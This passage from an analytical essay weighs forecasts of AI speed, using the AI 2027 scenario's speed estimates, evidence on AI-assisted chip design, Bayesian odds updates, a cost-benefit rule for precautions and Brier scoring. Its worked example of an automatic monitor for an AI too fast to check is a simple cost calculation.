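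Yudkowsky goes too far in recommending that people never use this style of reasoning, which Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* quotes him calling "a doomed methodology". In a related Facebook discussion, a forecaster for the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that the top forecasters used this method "all the time". Commenters on Yudkowsky's post complained that the word "fallacy" lets people dismiss a calculation without finding a mistake in it. Yudkowsky's worst example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work. One commenter thought that estimate still looked plausible, and Kaufman had already revised it by removing steps that he thought very likely to succeed.

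Events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, so Trump's nomination doesn't prove that Silver's 2% was wrong, either. The stronger evidence is that once Trump had got through the first four stages, the markets gave a very different probability for the last two.

Correcting for forgotten routes can also go wrong. The forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite trick, making an event look likely by listing many ways it could happen. Ten independent routes with a 3% chance each would give a 26% chance overall. But operators can usually earn more by serving many users slowly, which is an obstacle for most routes to a very fast language model. The routes therefore tend to fail together, so their combined chance in the table is only 5%.

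### Stories that hide the steps

A good story can make people forget to multiply probabilities at all. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (Van Gelder, 2016) connects Yudkowsky's argument with this mistake, which people allegedly make about chains of independent events. Each new detail makes a story easier to picture, but it can only make the whole story less likely. If ten details each have an 80% chance, given the ones before, the chance that all of them come true is about 11%.

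In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who helped write the AI 2027 scenario, accepts that vague statements are more likely to be true than specific ones. But he says that working out a specific future in detail is valuable even if that future is unlikely. This is a good defence as long as readers don't treat the scenario as a forecast of every detail.

AI 2027 gives speeds specific enough to check. In the scenario, a fictional company runs 200,000 copies of a model at 30 times human speed in March 2027, and 300,000 copies of a better model at about 50 times human speed in September. For the March figure, Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, assume in their notes that the model is as demanding as one with 10 trillion parameters and runs on 6% of the company's computing power.

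Dean derived these speeds mainly from memory bandwidth, without fully accounting for delays between chips. In his table, the average speed rises from 230 tokens per second in early 2027 to 430 at the end of the year, as the models shrink from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion. For early 2027, the table lists 300,000 copies at 23 times human speed, while the story has 200,000 at 30 times. This difference is small because an operator can run fewer copies faster. The difference at the end of 2027 is harder to explain. Dean's summary has a million copies running at 50 times human speed, which is nearly twice the total output in the table.

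So far, the hardware has arrived sooner than Dean expected. Dean projected a Cerebras wafer with a bandwidth of 34 petabytes per second for 2027 or 2028, and Cerebras launched one with 43 in August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol already runs faster than the models in AI 2027 do in September 2027, so serial speed is no longer a good reason to doubt the scenario. The number of copies could still be a good reason, because nobody has publicly shown hundreds of thousands of copies of a leading model running at 30 times human speed.

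A reader can accept the scenario's speeds and still expect its other events to happen later. Its authors chose a year they considered among the most likely, but their median estimates for artificial general intelligence ranged from 2028 to 2035. They also thought progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than in the story.

### Can AI shorten the wait?

The engineers behind earlier hardware promises had no AI to help them. If AI now does much of the work, a forecast based on their record could be too pessimistic, at least where the main obstacle was a shortage of engineering time.

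AI has clearly made the design stage faster. *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design* (2023) reported that an AI method had designed a processor in under 5 hours, while an equivalent one took about 5,000 hours of human work. But the processor performed like an Intel 80486SX, a chip from the early 1990s. In *Design Conductor* (2026), Krishna, Krishna and Chin gave an AI agent a 219-word description, and within 12 hours it had a complete layout for a processor comparable to a cheap Intel chip from 2011.

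Two months later, the same team had an agent design a far more complicated circuit, for running language models, which took it 80 hours. In *Design Conductor 2.0*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) estimate that getting a new chip design ready for the factory usually costs over $400 million and takes 18 to 36 months. Their agent's circuit was only one block of such a chip, and instead of having it manufactured, they mapped it to an FPGA, a chip that engineers can rewire after it is made.

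Testing is harder to shorten because nobody can patch a mistake in finished silicon, and the masks that print an advanced chip's pattern can cost over $30 million. Krishna and colleagues had too few servers to simulate their design with more than 64 tokens of context, and found that human review was the main bottleneck. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), agents carried out 115 simulations but only four runs on a physical board, and a person still set the goals and approved the work.

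Architect Labs, a startup, announced in August 2026 that its AI had designed and verified an AI chip called Redwood in under two weeks, from a specification written by two people. According to Wallstreetcn's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款！*, the system can redesign and recheck the hardware within 48 hours of a change, except for tests of the whole chip, which have to wait for conventional design software. So far, Redwood runs only on an FPGA, and its claimed throughput of 1.75 times that of an Nvidia chip is a projection.

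Results like these can shrink under less favourable test conditions. Downing (2026), in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, reports that in tests before manufacture, an AI-designed processor called Frostbite had 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simple conventional processor. On the 15 workloads that AI had not tuned, the figure was 3.83.

The best evidence from a manufactured chip is Jalapeño, which OpenAI developed with Broadcom to run language models. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that its models had improved circuits used in the chip. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) found in *OpenAI Jalapeño* that, on several open models, it beat every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip they had been able to test. They put the time from the first hiring to the finished design at about 16 months. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026) gives about nine, presumably counting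 from a later start. Roach (2026) reports in *‘This is how AI should be used’* that OpenAI halved the typical development time. AI may deserve only part of the credit, because the work began in mid-2024, when models were much weaker.

Jalapeño also shows how much time remains after the design is finished. Its design took 16 months from mid-2024, so it finished in late 2025, and the first outside test results came out about ten months later, in August 2026. If AI had cut the design time to two weeks, the project would still have taken over ten months instead of 26, a speed-up of about 2.5 times.

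Even so, that would make a large difference to the fast language model. With 26-month projects, a company could finish only one new chip by the end of 2030 and be most of the way through a second. With projects of ten and a half months, it could finish four. To supply the missing factor of 133, each chip would have to be 11.5 times as fast as the last if there were two generations, or 3.4 times as fast if there were four. Even 3.4 times is far more than the 1.5-fold gain from Cerebras's latest system.

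Research sped up by AI would help the superconducting network less. Its engineers mainly need better light sources and reliable ways to stack layers, and they have to make and cool real wafers to find out what works. AI could suggest better experiments, but it would also help rival engineers improve silicon, and improvements in silicon are what undermined IBM's superconducting computer. Faster research also can't fix a claim like D-Wave's, where the problem was a weak baseline.

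A forecaster can add this evidence by multiplying the odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true / chance of the evidence if it is false)

The evidence on chip design might be twice as likely if the fast language model arrives on time as if it doesn't. That would raise the probability of on-time arrival from 12% to about 21%. A ratio of 4 would raise it to 35%. For the superconducting network, a ratio of 1.2 seems generous and gives about 1.4%. This update is valid only if the forecaster's earlier numbers left out AI-assisted design. Dean expected AI-assisted design to have little effect by 2027, raising average chip efficiency to 2.4 times an H100's instead of 2.2, so the effect probably depends on how many generations of chips there is time for.

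### When a feasibility argument is enough

A low probability can still be a good reason to act. A precaution is worth its cost if:

p × a × L > C

Here p is the probability of the event, L is the loss it would cause, a is the share of that loss the precaution would prevent, and C is the precaution's cost. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a company's AI will soon work too fast for people to check, and that this could cause $10 billion of damage. An automatic monitor that prevented a fifth of the damage would be worth up to $20 million. If it costs $10 million, the company should buy it, even though the danger will probably never arise.

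In cases like this, a feasibility argument may be enough to justify a precaution, because it gives a reason not to treat the probability as zero. The argument is strongest when the precaution is cheap and would be useful anyway. It is much weaker support for an expensive precaution, since someone can justify almost any cost by multiplying a tiny, invented probability by an enormous loss. The forecaster also needs some evidence that the precaution would work.

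A feasibility argument can't show when a million-fold speedup will arrive, because the physics that permits it will be the same in 2040 as in 2140. Such an argument is also poor support for an investment. A $100 million stake might return $1 billion if the superconducting network met its full claim by 2040, and nothing otherwise. With a 1.4% chance of success, the average return would be $14 million. An investor would need some other way to make money, such as selling small chips that control fast machinery.

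### Keeping score

The Brier score measures how good a set of probabilities was once the outcomes are known. For each forecast it is:

(p − o)<sup>2</sup>

The outcome, o, is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's overall score is the average across all their forecasts, and lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. A forecaster who gives the fast language model a 21% chance of arriving will score 0.04 if it doesn't arrive and 0.62 if it does.

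The score doesn't separate small probabilities very well. If the superconducting network doesn't arrive, a forecaster who said 1% scores 0.0001 and one who said 5% scores 0.0025. Even if 1% is exactly right, the first forecaster's score will be better on average by only (0.05 − 0.01)<sup>2</sup>, or 0.0016, so it would take a great many similar forecasts to tell the two apart.

Waiting until 2040 for one result would also teach forecasters very little. They can learn sooner by scoring smaller questions along the way:

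| Question | Illustrative forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will an outsider measure a leading model at 3,400 tokens per second for one user by the end of 2027? | 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Will anyone publish an efficiency of at least 1% for a light source on a superconducting chip by the end of 2028? | 15% | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| Will Great Sky have a working network with 100 million parameters by the end of 2029? | 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |

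If GPT-5.6 Sol's speed were growing fast enough to reach 100,000 tokens per second by the end of 2030, it would be at 3,400 by the end of 2027. If the best measured speed is still 1,000 by then, it will have to grow more than fourfold a year for three years to reach 100,000, and a forecaster should lower the 21% probability then rather than wait until 2030.
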